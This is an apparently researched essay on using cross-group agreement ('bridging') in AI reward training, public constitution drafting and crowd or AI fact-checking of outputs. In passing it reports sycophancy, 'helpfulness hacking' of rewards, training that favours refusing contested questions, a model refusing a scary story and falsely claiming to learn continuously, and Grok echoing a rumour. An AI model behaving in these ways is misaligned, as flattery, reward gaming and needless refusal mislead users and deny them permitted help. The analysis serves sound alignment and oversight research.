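A bridging reward might also reduce the sycophancy that ordinary training produces. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that assistants learn to agree with whoever they are talking to. Under a bridging reward, a model that flattered one side would lose the other side's approval. But the paper also argues that assistants should bring conflicts of values into the open, and a reward for agreement could discourage that.

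Training could also teach models to avoid contested questions. Unlike an AI note writer, a chatbot can't choose its subjects, but it can refuse to answer. If, hypothetically, 1% of real answers to contested questions passed and 5% of polite refusals did, training would favour refusal. Current AI judges, however, tend to favour answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that when people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, an AI judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

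There is stronger evidence that reward models favor one answer even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of human ratings. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the answer pairs in one set and 24% in the other. In one test, the reward model scored its preferred answer 1.57 points above the other when raters agreed and 1.22 points above it when they disagreed.

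The size of this gap did not show which pairs people disagreed about. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at detecting disagreement, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on such rewards would therefore push an AI model firmly towards one answer even where people are split. The effect under bridging could be larger or smaller, because most of the disagreements were about things such as length and format, and the reward models learned from ordinary ratings.

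Li and colleagues also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to produce notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Stronger training increases this risk. Halpern and colleagues explain that if a model can move far from its original behaviour, even a small error in the reward can change its answers greatly.

### Does training on consensus alone work?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested several ways of handling disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender, with about three people per answer. They then trained seven small and medium-sized models on the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models became:

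| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Training on consensus alone had by far the weakest effect, but the small amount of data could explain much of this result. Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the 1,761 answers, which left only about 260 to train on.

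It can't explain the whole table, though. Averaging the ratings and using one rater's rating both leave a single label per answer, yet averaging reduced toxicity more than 1.5 times as much. An average still reflects every rater's opinion, which seems to be useful information.

Consensus in this study also meant that everyone gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale. Bridging requires approval from people who usually disagree, but their ratings don't have to be identical. The study therefore gives reason for caution about discarding contested answers, but it doesn't directly test bridging.

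### Ways to use more of the ratings

Developers could train on graded scores instead of a pass mark. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the same ratings were collapsed into two categories. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found a related benefit when they used some people's answers to questions about social attitudes to predict those of a wider group. A trained statistical model needed about 44% fewer people than simple averaging to predict equally well from five-point answers, but it had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers.

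For bridging, this would mean training on the note intercept, as Li and colleagues suggest, rather than on whether X showed the note. The accurate answer about the vote count would then receive a higher reward than the vague one, even though both are below the threshold. Graded scores would not help if the second camp disliked the accurate answer so much that the answer's average fell below the vague one's.

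Asking raters for a single winner also discards information. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to 107 questions. For each question, three of them saw the same three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so a method that keeps only the winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people would date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

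Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support, so the 79% is close to what chance would produce. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but not that different communities agree on them. It also did not train a reward model.

Another option is to model disagreement directly. Max-min training does this with a separate reward model for each group. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict the spread of people's ratings as well as the average. The best versions scored 0.62 and 0.65 at detecting disagreement on two datasets, which is better than chance but far from reliable. These models predicted preferences about as well as standard models did.

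A developer who knows that people disagree must still decide how the AI model should answer. One proposal is to have the model give each answer as often as people hold that view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to train models this way. This approach may suit questions about values, but it is risky for questions of fact. If 30% of people believed the false claim about the vote count, a model that matched public opinion would repeat it 30% of the time.

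Developers could also collect more contested cases. *ReviewRL* (2025) describes a similar approach for an AI system that reviews scientific papers. Most papers in its data had middling ratings, so the researchers removed some of these and repeated papers with very high or low ratings. This helped keep the system from giving every paper a middling score.

The same approach would require much more rating work for bridging. In the example of 1,000 answers, raters would have to assess 9,600 contested answers, 24 times as many as before, to find 96 that pass. A developer could instead count each of the four passing answers 24 times, but the AI model might then learn the quirks of those four.

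Giving contested cases more weight could still help, because a reward model can get even a unanimous judgement wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for simple reward models. Such a model uses the same limited set of parameters for every answer, so fitting the most common comparisons well can make it reverse the order of a pair on which all raters agree. If contested subjects supply only 4% of the passing answers, the little agreement on them is especially easy to lose this way.

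None of these methods gets raters to accept a correct answer they would otherwise reject. Where developers can check answers against a reliable record, they could reward accuracy directly, as they already do for mathematics and code.

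## Does agreement across groups suit the drafting of an AI constitution?

Companies revise the principles for their AI models over months, so people have much more time to agree on a principle than on a note. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI usually aims for its Model Spec, a public document of principles, to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead. Even several weeks of voting would fit that schedule. A more serious worry is that opposing groups will agree only on general principles and leave the hard choices to the company or the model.

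### The first public constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project tested the idea with 1,002 people in the United States. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region. But they invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this condition had produced too many unusable answers.

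The participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements because they were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

Polis found two opinion groups among the participants, one almost twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

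group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Multiplying the shares gives each group a strong influence, whatever its size. If the two sides in the earlier example were Polis groups, Note A would score 0.64, Note C 0.60, Note D 0.25 and Note B 0.

The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723. A statement could reach it with 85% agreement in both groups, or with 100% in one and 72% in the other. None of the four notes would have passed. The median statement scored 0.70, so somewhat fewer than half of the statements passed. X shows only about a tenth of proposed notes, even though its rule is generally easier to satisfy. People seem to agree much more readily on how a chatbot should behave in general than on whether a particular post needs a correction.

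Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cutoff of 0.723 came from matching that number, not from a judgment about how much agreement was enough. Chance also affected which statements passed. The 275 statements averaged at most 139 votes each, with about 49 from the smaller group. With 49 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

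The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced a constitution with 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to choose between two answers, and developers train on its choices.

### How the trained model behaved

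Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public constitution, and the other used Anthropic's own, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The two documents shared about half of their concepts, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. People who chatted with both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred Anthropic's model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

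The public model was more willing to answer some factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it said no and explained the evidence, while the other model said it had no view. This suggests a possible advantage of agreeing on principles instead of individual answers. People who would reject a particular correction may still support a general rule that the model stick to the facts, and the model can then apply that rule to the claim they disagree about.

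Popular principles also had effects that voters may not have foreseen. One favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, while the other model correctly said that it did not learn from its conversations. Another principle favoured the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story when asked for one.

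These examples come from prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often such answers occur. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained this way follow a particular principle.

### What did the groups fail to agree on?

Under the public constitution, the model should encourage the common good and respect human autonomy. Both groups broadly supported each principle. But the groups split on a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and on another that put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The participants agreed on both values but not on which should come first, so the constitution does not rank them.

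The 21 statements that the researchers supplied to start the vote show a similar pattern. The researchers had marked eight as potentially controversial, including statements about free speech, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities. Only one of the eight, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final constitution, compared with at least ten of the other 13. Some of the controversial statements may have failed because they were unpopular with everyone, but the safer statements clearly did better in the vote.

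Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Three principles could conflict over the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count, since one favours the answer most grounded in facts, another favours information that reflects all sides, and a third favours acknowledging more than one correct answer. The moon landing example suggests that the model would put facts first. But it declined political questions more often than the other model, so it might treat a question about election fraud as a matter of opinion.

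Halpern and colleagues argue that somebody still has to use discretion when principles conflict, even if the public chose them. *C3AI* cites evidence that training on a few general principles made assistants relatively harmless, but that more specific principles gave developers finer control over the assistants' behaviour.

Principles can be vague even when opposing groups do not have to approve them. Anthropic's own constitution, for example, asks for answers that are "wise, peaceful, and ethical". But it also includes some trade-offs. One principle discourages medical advice but allows general questions about medicine, and another asks for harmless answers that are not too preachy. The public process made such trade-offs less likely, because participants mostly voted on short statements that each expressed one idea.

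*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the principles most participants chose would also govern the model for people who disagreed. The formula weakens this objection, since every principle had the support of at least 72% of each group, but does not remove it, because Polis protects only the groups it finds in the votes. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of each group and all its members reject a principle. If 95% of everyone else agrees, the principle scores 0.73 and passes. An ethnic or religious minority could be in this position, and the researchers would have had trouble noticing because their recruitment tools did not track race.

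### OpenAI's test with specific answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, to judge specific answers instead of general principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might reasonably differ, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

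The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and the model's earlier training on human preferences may have pushed its rankings closer to the participants'. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Community Notes raters also often disagree about the first and last of these.

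Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the AI firm OwnYourAI, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec already allowed "general persuasive political content". The new version clarifies that this means content for a broad audience, on any political topic, politician or party. It still bars content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

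OpenAI declined two proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI thought the risk of mass political targeting was too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but said it needed more research and better safeguards first.

The first refusal shows that public agreement has a limit besides vagueness. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a tailored political message may look harmless on its own but not when somebody sends a million of them. Someone has to consider these wider effects, though it need not be the company. OpenAI also looked for preferences shared across the whole crowd rather than between opposing groups, and it did not ask participants whether they approved of the final wording.

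### What happens to conflicting answers?

The same study also collected participants' reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of these and rated criteria from −10 to 10. The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other, while a shorter version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other.

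The published examples show what the shorter version loses:

| User's question | Criteria in the shorter version | Disagreement in the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | Cite evidence; explain the pros and cons | Take a clear side, or stay balanced? |
| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women as leaders? | Warn about the law; challenge stereotypes | State a moral objection, or avoid judging the user? |
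| What are the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal? | Stay neutral; cite evidence; mention gender equality | Explain the Islamic context, or leave religion out? |

On basic income, the shorter version settles the disagreement in favour of balance. On the other two questions, it drops both sides, and a developer who used only this version would not know that either question had come up. The researchers did not use bridging here, and they warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among participants. A bridging rule might protect smaller groups better, but it would be even more likely to drop a criterion that divides people.

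Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts. In 75% of comparisons, the full version correctly predicted which of two answers the crowd ranked higher, and the shorter version did so in 76%. Removing the disagreements therefore made the criteria no worse at predicting the average ranking. But an average can stay the same while a minority loses a criterion it cares about. Both versions predicted individual participants' choices only a little over 60% of the time.

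### Can deliberation create agreement?

A vote finds only the agreement that already exists. In deliberation, people can also change a proposal until more of them accept it.

The best-known AI system for this purpose is the Habermas Machine, a successor to the DeepMind system that Bakker and colleagues built. Tessler and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It adds a round of deliberation in which group members criticise the AI's draft and the AI revises it. In tests with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together.

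Konya and colleagues suggest using a similar method to combine proposals that would each fail alone. An AI constitution could contain such compromises. For example, participants who reject giving absolute priority to either the common good or liberty might accept a rule that respects a user's choices unless those choices could harm other people.

In dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, discussion resolved a disagreement that a vote would only have recorded. Israeli Jewish participants had listed "the justification for the attack on October 7" as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that ruling this out would also stop people from explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed that it was unacceptable to claim the attack was morally right, but acceptable to analyse its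 causes.

Konya and colleagues first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue, which produced ten statements. For each statement, the researchers published the agreement rate of the least supportive of the three groups:

| Statement | Lowest agreement in any group |
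|---|---|
| Recognise the right of both peoples to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

Participants ranked the ceasefire demand first among the five demands to world leaders, so agreement did not favour only empty statements. But none of the ten statements says where a border should run or what terms the two sides should accept in negotiations. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract" statements and that bridging methods probably favour them. They suggest combining the bridging score with a measure of how concrete a statement is.

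The results can't show how strong this tendency was, because the researchers deliberately published only some of the points of agreement and none of the statements that failed. The study also had no control group that only voted.

Deliberation takes longer than voting, but it is fast enough for drafting a constitution. Each cycle of the dialogues took a few weeks. A language model condensed the participants' statements in a few hours, work that can take months in politically sensitive negotiations. Representatives of each side reviewed the text, and all participants could then vote on the final wording. OpenAI's exercise did not include this final vote, which would have shown whether participants recognised their views in the changes.

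### Leaving disputed points open

Drafters could also publish disagreements without resolving them, as the full version of CoVal does for individual prompts. A constitution could list the proposals that divided people, show how each group voted and explain what the company decided. Outsiders could then see which rules have public support and which are the company's own choice, though this would not create more agreement.

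Another possibility is to let users decide. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. If one person wants a blunt assistant and another wants a gentle one, they don't need to agree on a style. OpenAI still has to choose the defaults, and it acknowledges that they are powerful.

User choice works badly when an answer affects other people. Tailored political messages, for example, are meant to persuade people other than the user who requests them. Personal settings also suit factual questions poorly. In the Model Spec, truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that this at least makes any change in factual stance transparent. But if people on each side told their assistants to accept that side's account of the Los Angeles vote count, the assistants would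 reproduce the disagreement.

### Who writes the rules now?

OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec. According to the company's 2026 account, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and dozens of employees have contributed text. A broad group from across the company approves the final version. The public can influence it through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises like the one in 2025, but does not vote on the document.

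OpenAI has involved the public for several years. It says its Collective Alignment team grew out of a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The method Konya and colleagues used with the peacebuilders began in the same programme. When OpenAI updated the Model Spec in February 2025, it was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future. But the exercise later that year led only to changes in particular passages of a document employees had already written.

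Anthropic's public constitution was also an experiment alongside the company's own rules. Huang and colleagues write that a small group of developers chose the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. The large overlap between the two documents, like the 80% agreement in OpenAI's study, suggests that the public would have approved of much of what the companies wrote anyway, but it does not mean that the public had much say in it.

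OpenAI's employees also report that they can often reach consensus among themselves, especially once they describe a trade-off precisely. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put more specific rules to a public vote, but colleagues at one company are likely to have more in common than the opposing groups in a bridging system.

The public has the least influence over the rules that users can't change. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Public input can therefore most easily change the defaults, which users can often override themselves.

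## Can crowds that must agree monitor AI outputs in real time?

Developers can wait for ratings when they train a model or draft its constitution. Monitoring leaves less time because the outputs are already reaching people or changing files. A crowd can monitor an output only if volunteers can see it and many other people see it too, so that one correction helps all of them. Enough people with opposing views must also be willing to rate it, and they need time to agree before the harm happens.

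### Which outputs could a crowd check?

| Output | Public? | Shared audience? | Time before harm | Willing raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral AI-made post | Yes | Large | Hours | Often, but they may not agree |
| Public chatbot reply | Yes | Usually tiny | Minutes | Rarely |
| Private chat | No | One person | Seconds to days | None |
| Agent's action | Rarely | None | Often seconds | None without access and technical skill |

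Viral AI-made posts come closest to meeting the conditions. X shows notes on doctored images and videos more often than on most subjects, and millions of people may see the same fake. The main obstacle is time, because about three-quarters of reposts typically happen before a note appears.

Public chatbot replies have a much smaller audience. On X, users can tag Grok under any post, and it answers in public. For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected 169,137 of these exchanges from spring 2025. The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, so almost a quarter of those viewers would have to be contributors who rated it. Notes on replies by ordinary users are also extremely rare. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren looked up 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, and only one had a note showing.

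In a private chat, only the user can report an error, and users often ask a question because they don't know the answer. A user could publish the chat for others to rate, but by then they would already suspect a problem.

AI agents meet none of the conditions for this kind of monitoring. The record of what an agent did usually stays with the company or customer that runs it, and may contain passwords or personal data. The median wait for a verdict on an X note is six hours, and an agent that took one action every ten seconds would take 2,160 actions in that time.

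### How much could a crowd check?

Volunteers on X supplied 33.6 million ratings in the roughly 200 days that R Street Institute studied, or about 165,000 a day. AI-written notes used 304 ratings per note shown. At that rate, 165,000 ratings would be enough to show about 540 notes a day. X showed about 200 a day because human-written notes used far more ratings per note shown.

The number of chatbot messages is far larger. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's research summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The figure is probably higher now, since OpenAI's audience has kept growing (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

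Suppose an automatic filter flagged one exchange in 10,000 for the crowd to check:

| Quantity | Per day |
|---|---|
| Flagged exchanges | 250,000 |
| Ratings needed, at 304 per label | 76 million |
| Ratings available on X | 165,000 |
| Labels those ratings could support | 540 |

The crowd could label about 0.2% of the flagged exchanges. Labeling one day's flagged exchanges would take more than twice as many ratings as X collected in the whole study period. Even if ten ratings were always enough to produce a label, the crowd could label only 16,500 exchanges, or 6.6% of those flagged. To keep the workload at 540 labels, the filter would have to flag only about one exchange in 4.6 million.

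Recruiting more people would help only a little. R Street's data included about 1.4 million participants, who each averaged one rating every eight or nine days. If they all rated one item a day, they could support about 4,600 labels a day, less than 2% of what the filter flagged. They would also have less reason to take part, because 304 ratings on a viral post can produce a correction that thousands of people read, but on a private chat they would help only one person.

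The flag rate is an assumption, and a company could pay raters instead of relying on volunteers. But even if either number were off by a factor of ten, most flagged exchanges would still go unchecked.

### Can AI check posts instantly?

Many people already use Grok as an instant fact-checker. In *@Grok Is This True?*, first posted in December 2025, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, to check posts on X between February and September 2025.

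Wack and Warren found a median wait of 59 seconds for Grok's answer in early 2026, but someone has to ask first. In Bobek and colleagues' data, users who wanted a post verified asked a median of six hours after it was published. Grok therefore removes the wait for raters but still depends on someone noticing the post. The crowd took much longer. Posts that got a shown note waited a median of 21 hours for it, and in 85.7% of these cases someone had called on Grok before the note appeared.

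Grok also answers questions about many posts that never get a shown note. Wack and Warren found a shown note on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and on only 7.0% of those that Grok judged false.

Community Notes can't meet about half of this demand. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the questioned posts as true, and Community Notes can't display notes that confirm a post. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. A doubtful reader can learn from an AI reply that a post is accurate, but can infer almost nothing from the absence of a note.

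The drawback is that Grok's answer appears in a reply that few people open, so anyone who reposted the claim without asking about it will probably never see the answer.

### How accurate are the instant answers?

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. On an initial 100 posts, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, cited in *Fact-check?*, used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, 57.9% against 59.3%. Grok therefore matched a professional roughly as often as another professional did. Because the professionals often disagreed with each other, Grok's disagreement with them on about four posts in ten can't be read as its error rate.

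Comparisons with Community Notes have a similar problem. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the same research found Grok and Perplexity judged 21 to 28% of posts that Community Notes had labeled misleading to be true. Some of these cases may not be contradictions, because in Wack and Warren's data, 37.4% of the notes shown on posts Grok judged true dealt with framing, context or side details rather than disputing the main claim.

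AI systems do well on recent news once reliable reports exist. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots for 14 days on factual questions about emerging news. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly on average, and the best models reached about 95%. These conditions were favourable because the questions had known answers, whereas a new rumour may have no published answer yet.

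That is also when a label could prevent the most sharing. In the first hours of the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count, Grok's replies called the result anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. They accurately disputed the claim only after corrections had appeared online. DiResta explains that a chatbot has no special access to the facts of a breaking event and mostly finds what is already circulating, which is often the rumour. Some contributors wrote notes citing Grok as proof of the false claim.

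ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes similar problems when users asked Grok about images from that year's conflict in the Middle East. Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, but at other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh. Glauser gives a domestic example, in which Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

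Better models alone may not solve this. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models did poorly on a demanding test of grading the accuracy of claims, even with web search. Access to high-quality, curated evidence helped more than advanced reasoning. Newer models now exist, but they still can't retrieve evidence that nobody has published.

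Grok's answers are also hard for readers to check. A note on X must normally cite a source that readers can open, but only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### Do both parties trust AI fact-checks?

Renault and colleagues found that users who asked the AI system Grok to check posts were much more likely to be Republicans, while users who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both groups mostly asked about posts by Republicans.

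The researchers then showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Perplexity's name had no such effect. Whether readers see an AI verdict as neutral can thus depend on the company or owner they associate with it.

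General trust in AI may be less of a problem. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment in which 291 people in the United States trusted posts checked by AI about as much as posts checked by people.

Trusting an AI can also do harm when it is wrong or unsure. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used an older model to fact-check political headlines. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks could still leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

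AI replies might also reduce participation in crowd annotation. Indicator reports that Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok joined X to project participation in Community Notes without it. Over the next three months, requests, active contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. This evidence is only suggestive, because other changes on X in the same months could have had the same effect. If Grok did cause the shortfall, any design that pairs fast AI with slow human review could weaken the human review.

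### Designs that use agreement where it is strong

A consensus rule works best when there is time to wait and the sample of cases is manageable. Platforms and AI developers could give the urgent decisions to something faster and use the crowd to correct it:

| Design | What triggers action | Who can reverse it | Main risk | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional label | A detector's score or users' questions | The crowd, later | Wrong labels in the first hours | Not in the large note programmes |
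| Expert panel | Fast spread and serious possible harm | The panel or an appeal body | Real or perceived bias, too few experts | Yes |
| Crowd sets standards | A scheduled review | A later vote | Vague rules | Yes, in experiments |
| Crowd audits a sample | A random draw | The operator, after bad results | Rare harms missed | Only in part |
| Crowd hears appeals | A complaint by someone affected | A new group of raters | Organised or endless appeals | Yes, by Meta |

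With provisional labels, software would label a suspicious post at once, and raters would later confirm or remove the label. X currently shows a note only after raters approve it, even when AI wrote the note.

The number of wrong labels depends heavily on which posts the software checks. Suppose it catches 90% of misleading posts and wrongly flags 5% of accurate ones. If 1% of posts are misleading, scanning 10,000 posts would produce 90 correct labels and 495 wrong ones, so 15% of the labels would be correct. Among posts that users had already questioned, Grok judged about 49% to be false when it gave a clear verdict. If the software checked only questioned posts and 49% of them were misleading, the same error rates would make 94% of its labels correct.

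This improvement comes with a delay, because users typically don't ask about a post until six hours after it appears. According to the earlier repost figures, a label that appeared immediately and expired after 15 hours would be up for about three-quarters of a post's reposts. If it reduced sharing by 46% during that time, it would prevent about a third of all reposts. A label that appeared after six hours and expired at the same time would be up for only about a quarter of the reposts and prevent about 12%, which is no better than a typical note today, although many more posts could have such a label.

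These estimates are probably optimistic. The 46% comes from notes that opposing raters had approved and that explained what was wrong. A machine's warning might persuade fewer people, particularly if it said only that a post was under review. More labels could also mislead people about the remaining posts, since in earlier experiments cited in *Fact-check?*, labelling some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

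The most important choice is what happens to a label when raters deadlock. If labels expired unless both camps confirmed them, the correction to the Los Angeles rumour would have stayed up during the hours when the rumour spread fastest, then disappeared. If labels stayed unless both camps rejected them, one camp could protect a false label as easily as it can now block a true one. Expiry seems safer for disputed posts because it limits how long the software's mistakes last.

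For AI agents, the equivalent of a provisional label is a pause. A program could stop an agent before it deletes files or sends money, and a person with access to the record could let it continue. The likely error is an unnecessary delay, which is usually easier to fix than a deleted file. Public raters would not decide individual cases, but they could help decide which kinds of action require a pause.

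A small panel of experts can investigate a new claim by calling the people involved, which neither a chatbot nor a crowd of volunteers does reliably. During the 2020 US election, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a Rumor Control website that answered viral allegations about voting. DiResta considers the site highly useful because CISA was in touch with local officials and had the staff to publish explanations.

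Experts could not handle 250,000 flagged chats a day, so software would have to pass them only the urgent cases. Glauser reports that Cameron Martel, an assistant professor of marketing at Johns Hopkins, suggested that AI could refer breaking news and claims it cannot easily verify to human fact-checkers. A surge in users' questions could also prompt a referral. Indicator runs a public dashboard of the posts that users most often ask Grok to check, reasoning that many questions are a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers.

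Expert labels can still influence people who distrust experts. Martel's team showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans. According to Glauser, fact-checkers' warnings reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25% overall, and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Political pressure may be a greater problem for the panel than distrust. President Trump fired Chris Krebs, who led CISA, after the 2020 election and later had him investigated.

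Crowds can spend weeks on standards, audits and appeals. Anthropic and OpenAI have already tested using crowds to set standards in their constitution experiments. The results suggest that raters could agree on a rule such as "label altered footage of a disaster" more easily than on whether to label a particular video of a politician.

An audit also needs far fewer ratings than full coverage. Rating each of 1,000 randomly chosen automatic labels 30 times would take 30,000 ratings, less than a fifth of X's daily supply. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the raters could recognise them, the audit would measure the error rate to within about two percentage points. Raters would fail to agree on some labels, so the operator would have to publish the unresolved share alongside the error rate instead of counting those labels as correct.

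Audits are much worse at finding rare failures that the software never flagged. If one chat in 10,000 contained a serious error, raters would have to read about 30,000 random chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To audit private chats, the company would also need users' consent or a reliable way to remove personal details. Auditing test conversations would avoid this problem but might miss what real users ask.

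Appeals direct the crowd's attention to cases where someone thinks the system made a mistake. Authors can already request reviews on Meta's platforms, which protects them from wrong labels, but nobody has the same incentive to appeal when a label is missing. A fair system would also let readers appeal when the software leaves a post unlabeled.

### Does fast action bring back the central referee?

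Platforms adopted bridging partly so that no company or panel of experts would decide what is true. A provisional label returns some of that power to the company, even if a crowd can remove the label later, because the company chooses the detector, its threshold and the definition of an urgent case. A government could press the company to treat criticism as urgent misinformation, and most of the damage would happen before raters could object.

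Defenders of provisional labels can reply that X already makes such choices. It decides how much agreement a note needs, and its own accounts write most of the notes it shows. When a false post goes unlabelled for 15 hours, that also results from rules X chose. But publishing a false accusation is a different kind of error from withholding a correction, and a company that does it may lose the trust that bridging was meant to earn.

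The central power would be easier to accept if it were narrow and temporary. A platform could limit provisional labels to published categories, mark them as software-generated, log every decision and let the labels expire unless they won broad approval. Outsiders would need the log to check whether the detector treated one side more harshly. On X, they could compare the log with the public ratings, but Meta does not yet publish the data needed to do this.

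The panel also doesn't have to consist of experts or company staff. Martel and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans both preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople in general. But Glauser reports that people could trust a lay jury at least as much as experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each political side and let its members consult each other. Such a jury could meet quickly and decide by majority, so neither side could veto a decision alone. It would still need reliable evidence, and someone would have to choose its members.

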